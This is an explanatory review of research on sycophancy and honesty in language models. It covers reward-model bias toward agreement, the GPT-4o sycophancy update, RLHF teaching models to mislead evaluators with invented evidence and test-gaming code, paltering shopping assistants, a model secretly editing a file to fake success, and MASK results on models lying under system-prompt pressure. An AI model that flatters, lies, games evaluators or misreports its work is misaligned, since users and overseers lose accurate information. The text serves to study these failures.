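Optimising against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When the reward model picked the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the assistant adopted the user's wrong answers and repeated wrong attributions less often. During Claude 2's own reinforcement learning, biased feedback and repetition of wrong attributions became more common. Sycophancy was already present when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed.

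The same reward model selected less sycophantic answers when the researchers added a request for truthful answers before the conversation. It could therefore distinguish some true answers from agreeable ones, but didn't fully use this ability by default.

The team also wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a brief correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also chose the explained correction less often as the misconceptions got harder. This was a severe test, because the researchers had selected each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts for its high score from another reward model.

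In a final test, a model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 answers to each prompt, and the Claude 2 reward model picked one. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers agreed with the user. With a perfect judge, about 25% would still have agreed, presumably because the model had written no truthful answer to those prompts.

### Which stage of training adds sycophancy?

Separating the effects of SFT and preference training requires a copy of the model from each stage. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models whose developers had released such copies. Their factual test asked mathematical and medical questions, then challenged the answers, starting with a simple objection and ending with one that cited a source. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one. It also shows how often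 they took the user's side in Perez and colleagues' opinion test, where 50% would be neutral.

| Test and model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Facts, OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Facts, Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions, SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
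| Opinions, OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions, Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

A third test measured excessive approval in personal matters. Rates rose from 41–53% in the base models to 75–84% after SFT, and preference training changed them by at most 4 points. Across all three tests, preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The largest increase late in training was 11.7 points, for OLMo 3 on the opinion test, and came from reinforcement learning with checkable answers.

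The high rates for base models on factual questions seem to contradict the idea that later training teaches models to back down. Yao and colleagues' experiment helps to explain them. They tested 13 models from five families on multiple-choice questions and measured how strongly a suggestion moved the model as well as whether the answer changed:

gap = log p(model's own answer) − log p(suggested answer),

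push = gap without the suggestion − gap with it.

A model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a base model gives Canberra a probability of 0.90 and Sydney 0.05, a gap of 2.9 in natural log probability. After tuning, the probabilities are 0.990 and 0.005, a gap of 5.3. If a user's remark in favour of Sydney pushes the base model by 3 and the tuned model by 5, only the base model switches, even though the remark moved the tuned model more.

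Similarly, in the real models, tuning made the lead of the model's own answer two to twenty times larger, so tuned models switched less often when a suggestion came with the question. But tuning did not generally reduce the suggestion's weight. Every base model already gave a professor's claim more weight than an unreliable stranger's. When the researchers compared ten pairs of suggestions in base models and their released versions, 196 of 200 comparisons came out in the same direction. A user who insisted on an answer usually moved the models more than a professor who stated it.

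Models drop correct answers partly because of priming rather than deference. Mentioning that B was one of the options had at least half the effect of saying that a professor endorsed B, and in some cases the full effect.

The results differed when the user objected after the model had answered. If the user wrote only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that the team could test mostly kept their correct answers. The released models dropped more than half of the answers they held least firmly, and between 6 and 52% of those they held most firmly. SFT alone was enough to produce this behaviour.

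The effect was much stronger when the user named a wrong answer. Tuned models adopted the wrong answer 61 to 100% of the time when the user named it in reply to theirs, compared with 12 to 52% when the same sentence came with the question. OLMo 2 gave up even its firmest answers every time.

Tülu 3 was trained from the base model Llama 3.1 8B, which both studies tested. Llama gave up at most a fifth of its correct answers after the bare objection, but about half when the user named an alternative. Yang and colleagues measured 59%, probably because their challenges included arguments and citations. Both studies found that Tülu 3 gave way less often after DPO, while the OLMo models gave way more often. Whether DPO makes a model give way more or less often therefore seems to depend on the training data and methods.

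The habit can appear before SFT. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) reports that one measure of yielding rose from 0.24 to 0.59 in OLMo 3 when its developers added texts with instructions late in pretraining. Another model, Apertus 8B, rarely yielded until SFT, although its pretraining data also contained such texts. Yao and colleagues looked only at which answer letter the model chose, so their results may not apply to models that reason before answering.

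### When preference training favours agreement

Shapira and colleagues' theory explains why the effect of preference training can go either way. What matters is how raters compare answers that agree with a user's mistake with answers that correct it. The relevant quantity is

B = average of log[P(agreeing answer preferred) / P(correction preferred)],

taken over all such pairs. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters' choices and optimisation is weak, agreement increases when B is positive.

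Training can make corrections more common even when raters prefer an agreeing answer to most of them. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer to each of three dull corrections 60% of the time, but prefer it to a fourth, excellent correction only 5% of the time. The logarithms of the odds are 0.41 for each dull correction and −2.94 for the excellent one. Their average, B, is −0.43, so training would make corrections more common.

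Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person is likely to share the misconception. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers judged answers to other people's misconceptions, so people rating answers to their own prompts might well have been more lenient toward agreement.

Preference training can increase sycophancy even without biased raters, as it did in OLMo 3. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that DPO more than doubled how often OLMo 3 7B gave in to a challenge, and the increase persisted through later reinforcement learning. In the training data, most of the preferred answers came from a large Qwen 3 model and the rejected ones from a much smaller one. *Shaping & Monitoring Models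 through their Internal Representations* (2026) used a language model to look for sycophancy in this data, but it flagged less than 1% of the examples, and more of those were rejected answers than preferred ones.

Blank and colleagues trained 15 models with different pairs of answer-writing models. The result depended strongly on

log(sycophancy rate of the preferred model / sycophancy rate of the rejected model).

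DPO seems to have moved OLMo toward the general behaviour of the preferred model, including habits that were barely visible in the training answers. Removing the suspicious examples would do little to prevent this.

Yang and colleagues measured how strongly training examples activated a direction associated with sycophancy, and found similar averages for SFT and preference data. They concluded that SFT exposed the models to more sycophancy because the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. But DPO learns from differences between preferred and rejected answers, so a small, consistent difference can matter more than the number of examples. This weakens part of their case against SFT, since the preferred answers did activate the direction more than the rejected ones in all three model families. Much of the SFT data also came from models that had already gone through preference training,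 so some of its sycophancy may have come from that training.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. This was mostly the third form of sycophancy, but it shows what can happen when users' approval becomes part of the reward.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

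User ratings are a useful signal, but with enough weight they can give an agreeing answer a higher total reward than a correction. Suppose, hypothetically, that the primary reward scores a correction 0.5 points above an agreeing answer, while user ratings put the agreeing answer 1 point ahead. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the correction leads by 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. If they make up 40%, the agreeing answer leads by 0.1. Users who click thumbs-up are also rating answers to their own prompts, the situation Shapira and colleagues consider most risky.

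OpenAI did not run a specific test for sycophancy before releasing the update. The results of its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. The user trial was not an independent check, because it measured much the same approval that the new reward encouraged.

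OpenAI began the release on 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, 27 April, it had decided that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. Its explanation of the cause was an early assessment, and it published no experiment that removed only the new reward.

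### People trust the model that approves of them

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues examined approval of users' actions by 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. In one example, retold by the technology news site The Decoder, someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree because a park had no bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors should take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

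The headline result, that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", almost certainly means 49 percentage points. On ordinary requests for advice, people approved 39% of the time, and the paper labels the models' average lead of 48 as a difference from that baseline. The models therefore approved about 87% of the time; a 49% relative increase would have put the figure at only 58%. On posts to a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, models approved in 51% of cases. The human figure there was 0% by design, so a relative increase can't be calculated. The models also approved 47% of a set of harmful actions. The average of the three figures (48, 51 and 47) is about 49, which matches the headline number.

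The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model that either approved or disapproved of their actions. Those who received approval considered themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

Across the experiments, people rated the approving answers 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the approving model more, were more willing to use it again, and often described it as "objective" or "fair". A developer who used such ratings as a reward would encourage unjustified approval. Cheng and colleagues did not train a model this way, and their experiments compared approval with disapproval, without a neutral option. The experiments were also about personal advice, where people may value support more than in an answer about rice production.

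### Resisting a user who is right

Newer models still often change their answers to factual questions to agree with users. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in Jeripity Venkata's tests when the user mentioned a source that contradicted their answer. Some of the answers they dropped were wrong, so switching was not always a mistake.

A model that never gave way would keep its wrong answers even when users rightly objected. Suppose users object to 5% of a model's correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones. If the model is right 95% of the time on a subject, an answer that draws an objection is still about twice as likely to be right as wrong, so the model should usually keep it. If the model is right only 70% of the time, such an answer is more than four times as likely to be wrong as right, and the model should usually reconsider it.

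Tests that count only abandoned correct answers miss this difference. Yao and colleagues point out that the larger leads created by tuning make wrong answers harder to correct, as well as protecting right ones from bad suggestions. A model that abandons fewer correct answers may therefore only be less likely to change any answer, right or wrong.

Researchers have proposed that a model should keep a firmly held answer when a user objects without giving a reason, trust credible sources more than discredited ones, and yield more readily when it is less certain. None of the models they tested did all three, although each property appeared in at least one. When users named a wrong answer, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct adopted it almost every time if it had held its own answer loosely, but only about a quarter of the time if firmly.

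## Can human feedback reward sounding right over being right?

Human feedback can reward persuasive wrong answers, especially when evaluators can't check the facts. A model can win approval without being correct by agreeing with the user or by giving a better argument for a wrong answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the first direct test, with real evaluators, of whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. They found that it did, but flaws in the set-up weaken the result on one of their two tasks.

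### Three ways to score an answer

RLHF involves three functions of a prompt x and an answer y. T(x, y) scores the answer by what the developer wants, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. H(x, y) is the judgment of a person with limited time. The learned reward r(x, y), which training maximises, approximates H.

In over-optimisation, r keeps rising while the quality people see falls, so a developer can notice the problem by asking people to judge the outputs. A gap between H and T is harder to notice. The reward reflects the raters' weaknesses as well as their good judgement, so training can raise both r and H while T stays the same.

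If a model is correct with probability c, and people approve a share a of its correct answers and a share f of its wrong ones, then

approval = c × a + (1 − c) × f.

Suppose a model is correct half the time, and people approve 70% of its correct answers and 40% of its incorrect ones. They then approve 55% of its answers overall. If training raises the approval rate for incorrect answers to 65% and changes nothing else, overall approval rises to 67.5%. A developer who measures only approval would conclude that the model had improved.

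### Wen and colleagues' experiment

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories that average about 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem. The team trained both models, each with 7 billion weights, with SFT and then with PPO.

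For the stories, the team tried two reward models. One had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about such stories, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, the team had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded programs that passed the problem's two simplest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts. The correlation between two people's verdicts was 0.63, and the correlation between people's verdicts and actual correctness was only 0.49.

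The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the story. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing which model had written them, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
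|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the increase there doesn't come from a change in which questions it got wrong. With the task-specific reward, people's verdicts became less reliable than random guessing.

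Carelessness is unlikely to explain the effect, since the students spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for 71 to 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, so the effect was not caused by a few gullible people.

### How wrong answers became convincing

The story model invented evidence even before RLHF, but this evidence was often irrelevant or made no sense. After RLHF, it supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up quotations full of precise economic figures, and an evaluator cited those figures as the reason for agreeing. It also picked out real fragments of a story that seemed to support a wrong answer. Its arguments became more consistent too, whereas before RLHF it sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which made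 its mistakes easy to spot.

After RLHF, the model's incorrect programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while those it wrote before RLHF typically failed the first. In one case, the later program fooled the evaluator even though it passed only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier one. The later programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the student evaluators had to rely on their tests. Much of this happened because training rewarded the model for passing simple tests, and the evaluators wrote simple tests.

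These tactics don't show that either model knew the right answer and hid it, because Wen and colleagues did not measure the models' beliefs. They tried a probe that had detected deliberately flawed programs almost perfectly in another model, but it did little better than chance on their own model. One possible reason is that the model did not recognise its errors, in which case its answers were untruthful but not dishonest.

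### What the reward model could see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that neither reward model received the story. Each received only the question, the two options and the argument it was scoring, so it could reward plausibility but had almost no way to reward correctness. The original paper lists these inputs in an appendix but doesn't discuss the missing story.

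The language model lacked information too. During reinforcement learning, it saw only about the first 482 tokens of each story, which GPT-4o judged too little to determine the answer for 88.6% of the training examples. A model that can't find the right answer can raise its reward only by arguing better for a guess. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

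They then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 7B with Llama 3.1 8B, had the model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's prompt. With the Chatbot Arena reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, where the original model had stayed near 50%. (An appendix gives the figures as 36% and 70%.)

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original result to the missing text, but their control experiment only partly supports this. When they removed the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The full story therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, while the new model or the new prompts explain why accuracy stopped falling. Their prompts also described a system that marks which quotations match the story word for word. This makes invented evidence easier to catch, but ordinary raters often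 don't have such help.

They did not repeat the human evaluation either. Their corrected model still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong, and its wrong answers, though rarer, might have become more convincing.

Wen and colleagues replied that hiding the story imitates raters who have no time to check a long article, and that many companies also cut their inputs short. That fairly describes some rating work, but with the story hidden, the finding is about RLHF with a judge who can't consult the source rather than about standard RLHF.

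The programming result is stronger, although about a third of the problem descriptions exceeded the input limit and the 384-token output limit may have encouraged dense code. The critics said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

Time limits probably contributed on both tasks. Few people can read 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words) in three minutes. The experiment did not vary the time limit, the evaluators' skill or the size of the models, so it can't show how much each mattered.

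### Satisfied customers, bad purchases

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues found the same gap between approval and truth in shopping assistants. After RLHF, both Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B were far more likely to claim that a product had a feature it lacked.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team had trained these models on feedback from a simulated customer, played by a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. The assistant saw a table of each product's features, but the customer did not and had to take the assistant's word for them. The customer chose the more satisfying of two conversations before finding out whether the purchase met its needs.

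For a given purchase, the difference between immediate and later feedback is roughly

immediate rating = Σ b(s | y) U(s), later rating = Σ p(s) U(s).

The sums run over the possible facts s about the product, and U(s) is the value of the purchase if those facts hold. The customer's belief b depends on what the assistant wrote, y, so the assistant can raise the immediate rating with a false claim. The probabilities p come from simulating the outcome and don't depend on the assistant's claims. When the assistant was trained on immediate feedback, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose while the real value of their purchases fell below zero, which is worse than buying nothing.

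Liang's team then had 200 people shop with one of two assistants, the first trained on immediate feedback and the second on feedback given after the simulated customer learned the outcome. At the end of the conversation, people rated them almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71, and 64% regretted their decision with the first assistant, compared with 23% with the second. This is better evidence than the story task that people can approve of a misleading model, because the assistant had facts the customer lacked. But people chose from a fixed menu of questions and read replies written in advance.

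Some of the misleading answers contained no false statement. One customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, and the assistant's table listed this filter for two products but gave no filter type for the cheapest. After RLHF, the assistant recommended the cheapest, saying it "may meet your requirement", and didn't mention that the other two certainly did. *Machine Bullshit* calls this use of true statements to mislead paltering. In a regression, paltering reduced the value of the customer's purchase by 0.49 before RLHF and by 0.89 after, on a scale where the best purchase is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1. A test that counts only false statements would miss paltering, and human raters might too, since their agreement about which answers contained it was only slightly better than chance.

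### Did the model's beliefs survive?

Liang and colleagues concluded from these tests that RLHF had changed the model's commitment to the truth, not its beliefs. But their index of indifference is 1 minus the absolute correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims, so it can't show which of the two changed.

Suppose a model is sure that half of the products have a feature and the other half lack it. It claims the feature for 90% of the first half and 10% of the second, so the correlation between its beliefs and claims is 0.8 and the index is 0.2. If training raises these rates to 98% and 70% without changing the beliefs, the index rises to 0.62. But the index would also rise, to 0.60, if the claims stayed the same and a random quarter of the beliefs flipped.

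The paper's better evidence is a plot that groups cases by how likely the model thought the feature was. After RLHF, the model claimed more often that the product had the feature, especially when it thought this unlikely. This shows that the model's claims departed from its beliefs. Showing that the beliefs stayed accurate would require comparing them with the product table before and after training.

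The team measured belief with a yes-or-no question that had no "not specified" option. When the table didn't mention a feature, the assistant's claim about it was unfounded but didn't necessarily contradict what the assistant believed. The increase in false claims about absent features is therefore stronger evidence of dishonesty than the even larger increase in claims about unspecified ones.

The index is even less informative in the paper's tests of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, where it was between 0.95 and 0.99. Those tests used only cases with an unfavourable fact, so the models' beliefs probably varied little, which would push the correlation toward zero. The published correlations also appear to be misprinted. One is listed as −0.48 with an index of 0.952, but the formula gives an index of 0.52 for that correlation. All six pairs of numbers fit the formula if the correlations are a tenth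 of the printed size.

### Indifference and lying

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the term "bullshit" for speech produced without concern for the truth. A liar keeps track of the truth to hide it, whereas the bullshitter's "intention is neither to report the truth nor to conceal it", in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*. Hicks, Humphries and Slater applied the idea to ChatGPT in 2024.

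DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues that RLHF builds this indifference into models. Raters reward fluency, helpfulness and a confident tone, so a model learns to make assertions whether or not it has grounds for them. Despite the paper's title, DeVilling does not accuse models of lying, and attributes the indifference to the reward rather than to any intention. Better calibration alone would not fix it. A model could assign a probability of 70% to each of 50 answers, get 35 right, and still state all 50 without expressing doubt.

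Raters reward truth when they can recognise it, as Sharma and colleagues' analysis of preferences showed, so DeVilling goes too far in claiming that truth has no influence on the reward. Even the shopping assistant's claims still depended partly on the truth. After RLHF, it claimed a feature in 97.8% of cases where the product had it and 67.9% where it didn't, while a model completely indifferent to the truth would have claimed it equally often in both.

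A more basic objection is that Frankfurt's concept of bullshit concerns a speaker's motives, and a language model may have none. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit* argues that the concept doesn't apply to a system that isn't an agent. Wyatt, in *Output first*, would keep the word but define it by the quality of the output. Liang and colleagues, by contrast, treat models as agents with effective beliefs and aims.

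The distinction is still useful without assumptions about motives. If a model consistently stated the opposite of what it believed, the correlation between belief and claim would be close to −1, and a reader who knew this could reverse its answers. If its claims were unrelated to its beliefs, the correlation would be near zero and its answers would carry no information about those beliefs. Instructions alone don't reliably produce the second pattern. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three models followed instructions to tell the truth or lie, but each interpreted an instruction to bullshit differently.

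### Checkable tasks, experts and AI judges

Automatic checks help when they measure what the developer wants. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained their models on correctness. They rewarded the story model for choosing the right answer and scored the programs on all the official tests. Correctness rose, and false approvals increased far less than with the imperfect rewards. But the story model's explanations did not improve and often left evaluators unsure, because the reward depended only on the chosen answer.

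A check can also be too weak. The model that wrote the misleading programs was trained with an automatic, objective reward, but that reward covered only the two easiest tests. Training on checkable tasks avoids the raters' weaknesses only if the checks are hard to pass with a wrong answer.

The results may apply less to expert raters, who recognise more errors and can be given more time and access to sources. But the students in the programming study had relevant training and could run the code, and they still approved nearly half of the incorrect programs. Experts can also be misled when they see only part of what a model did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* describes a model that gives a welcome answer and secretly edits a file to make the answer look true. Even an expert who saw only the answer and the edited file would reward the model.

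AI judges can read a 5,000-token story in full, which removes one cause of the problem. But researchers usually test whether these judges agree with people, and if people prefer a persuasive falsehood, a judge that matches them perfectly will rate it higher too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, reports that training on AI feedback can match RLHF on summaries and dialogue. It also mentions a method that combines many biased AI labels with a few good human ones and is guaranteed to recover human preferences.

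Training that raises a judge's score can also lower performance on tests that a program scores. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), training with Skywork, a leading reward model, greatly improved results on AlpacaEval, where a language model picks the better answer, but notably worsened them on IFEval, where a program checks whether the answer followed instructions.

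## Do models say what they know when told to say otherwise?

Many do not, although how often models contradict their own beliefs differs greatly between developers and has fallen in Anthropic's models. In early 2025, ten leading models did so in 27 to 63% of situations designed to elicit it. Some Claude models released in 2026 did so in about 5% of similar situations, but a later one, Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 15%.

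### Why obedience can conflict with honesty

Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF both train a model to follow the instructions in its prompt. Neither loss function distinguishes "answer in French" from "tell customers that this product has never been recalled". Ouyang and colleagues allowed InstructGPT to follow both kinds of instruction.

Deployed assistants usually take instructions from both an operator, such as a shop that builds a customer service assistant, and a user. The operator writes a system prompt that the user doesn't see. Most system prompts set a tone or limit the topics, and an assistant that ignored them would be useless to the shop. But the operator can also use the system prompt to make the assistant tell every customer, falsely, that the capital of Australia is Sydney. Jeripity Venkata's tests with contradictory documents showed that explicit instructions strongly influence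 what models say.

### How MASK tells a lie from an error

Ren and colleagues built the MASK benchmark to measure how often models give in to such pressure. It has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each example goes through four steps.

1. The researchers choose a proposition with one open value, which is either yes or no or a number.
2. They ask the model about it three times in a neutral setting. For yes-or-no propositions they add two related questions. If the answers conflict, the model counts as having no belief.
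3. They give the model a pressure prompt, written by a person, in which a false statement would serve some other goal.
4. A language model acting as judge works out which value each answer implies, and a program compares the statement with the belief.

One of the propositions concerns whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The true rate was 11.4%. If a model answers "above 5%" all three times and also agrees that more than 20 million Americans were poor, which is more than 5% of a population of about 330 million, it has a consistent belief. An invented example of a pressure prompt might cast the model as press officer for a campaign that claims to have nearly ended poverty, and ask it for a statement about 2020.

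| The model's statement | Value the judge extracts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Fewer than one American in twenty was poor." | Not above 5% | Lie |
| "About 11% of Americans were poor." | Above 5% | Honest |
| "Some people say poverty has almost vanished." | None | Evasive |

If the model had wrongly believed that the rate was 3%, the first statement would count as honest, and only its accuracy would suffer. If its neutral answers had varied, no statement could count as a lie. The honesty score is

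honesty score = 1 − P(lie),

so evasive answers and missing beliefs raise it as much as honest answers do.

The researchers left out prompts that offer "new evidence", because these could change the belief itself, as a false passage might. They also removed direct instructions to lie. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a leaderboard based on the 500 private examples, reports how common each remaining situation is. In 27% of cases, the system prompt gives the model private facts and encourages it to mislead the user about them. These cases don't test stored knowledge, because the belief comes from the prompt. Another 20.6% concern well-known facts, and the rest are requests to continue a misleading draft, write disinformation, stand by an earlier falsehood or make up statistics.

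The people who wrote the pressure prompts tried them on seven models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the filter kept only prompts that had produced a dishonest response. This selection, like TruthfulQA's use of questions that GPT-3 had failed, makes the rates too high to estimate how often models lie in everyday use. The rates are more useful for comparing models.

### The results in 2025

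The table shows six of the models that Ren and colleagues tested. Of the ten in the paper's main table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least and Grok 2 lied most.

| Model | Openly honest | Lied | Evaded or had no belief | Accurate belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 78.6% |
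| DeepSeek V3 | 20.8% | 53.5% | 25.7% | 71.6% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 23.0% |

The highest rate at which any model openly stated its belief was 46% in the paper's text and 47.6% in its full results, so no model did so even half the time. Llama 3.1 405B scored 72.0% on the official measure and GPT-4o scored 55.5%, but the two openly stated their beliefs equally often. Llama 3.1 405B's higher score came from evasive answers and missing beliefs.

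When the researchers ran each pressure prompt ten times, the share that drew at least one lie rose to 63.0% for GPT-4o and 42.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the amount of computation used in training (rank correlation 0.87), while the honesty score fell (correlation −0.60). Part of that decline comes from the scoring, because a model can't contradict a belief it doesn't have. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the least knowledgeable models, had the best honesty score. When the researchers excluded cases without a belief, the decline became weaker, and in the version with ten attempts it disappeared. Larger models were therefore no more honest than smaller ones, but there is little evidence that they were less honest.

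Two simple remedies helped a little. An extra system prompt asking for honest and truthful answers raised the honesty score by 12.2% for Llama 2 7B and 8.8% for Llama 2 13B. The other remedy changed the models' internal activity. For each training text x, the researchers recorded the activity with an instruction to be honest (x⁺) and with one to be dishonest (x⁻), and calculated

v = Act(x⁺) − Act(x⁻), target = Act(x) + αv,

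where α sets the strength of the change. They then trained a small set of added weights in earlier layers to bring the activity of later layers close to the target. This raised the score by 6.6% for the smaller model and 13.1% for the larger. Both models were old and had lied on only a fifth to a quarter of the prompts to begin with, so the results may not carry over to models that lie more. Some of the gain could also be extra evasion.

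### Higher scores, and one that fell

Models from different developers varied widely on the private examples. Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning before it answered, scored 95.3% for honesty, according to Scale Labs. Other models from the first half of 2025 scored much lower, including Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental at 55.9%, Llama 4 Maverick at 49.7% and Mistral Medium 3 at 42.6%. Since a quarter to a third of responses are evasive or reflect no belief, a score of 95% probably means the model states its belief on 60 to 70% of the prompts.

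Reasoning before answering raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's honesty score from 72.3% to 82.1%. But OpenAI's o3-mini scored 49.7% at its lowest reasoning setting and 46.8% at its highest, so more reasoning doesn't make every model more honest. Reasoning presumably helps only if training has led the model to give honesty some weight when it reasons.

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported equally high honesty rates for that model, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and slightly lower rates for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web page that redraws the card's charts, gives 95.4% for Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic used the public examples, which a model could have seen in training, but this probably does not fully explain the high scores, because Claude Sonnet 4 had already done as well on the private examples.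 Differences of a few points also deserve caution because when Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automated ones only 86.4% of the time.

Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, did worse, with an honesty rate of 85%, compared with 91% for Mythos 5 and 95% for Opus 5, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of its system card. At those rates, Mythos 5.1 told about 136 lies on the 904 prompts that Anthropic used and Opus 5 told about 45, a difference too large to be chance.

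Anthropic traced the decline to system prompts that ask for false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. The model recognised in its written reasoning that the claim was false but went along with it, partly because of the system prompt and partly because it judged the response to be "low-harm". OpenAI's instructions for evaluating InstructGPT allowed a similar trade-off when little was at stake. Leaving this judgement to the model is a problem because it rarely has information about who will read the text.

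The same system card, however, reports that Mythos 5.1 received lower scores for dishonesty than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's automated audit, in which two investigator models put each Claude model through roughly 4,100 simulated investigations. Mythos 5.1 also claimed less often to have finished work it had not finished.

These findings are compatible because every MASK prompt pushes the model to say something false, while the audit covers many kinds of situations. Suppose 5% of an audit's scenarios involve an operator who wants the model to say something false. If lying rises from 9% to 15% in those scenarios, the overall rate rises by 0.3 percentage points. If it also falls from 3% to 2% in the other 95%, that lowers the overall rate by almost a point, so the model looks more honest on average. The audit also found that Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse more readily than Mythos 5, which suggests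 that its weakness on MASK is part of a broader tendency to comply. Claude Sonnet 5 shows a milder version of this pattern. Anthropic reports that it hallucinates much less than Sonnet 4.6 and is much less sycophantic, but is slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts.

A model's honesty under one kind of pressure is a poor guide to its honesty under another. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview includes a test with invented concepts and non-existent research. Testers asked directly whether a thing existed, then asked how people typically apply it, as if it were real. They counted a model as dishonest if it rejected the premise when asked directly but accepted it in the other question. Haiku 4.5 matched Mythos Preview on MASK, but *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports an honesty rate on false premises of 56.7% for Haiku 4.5 and 80.0% for Mythos Preview.

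### Honesty about the model's own work

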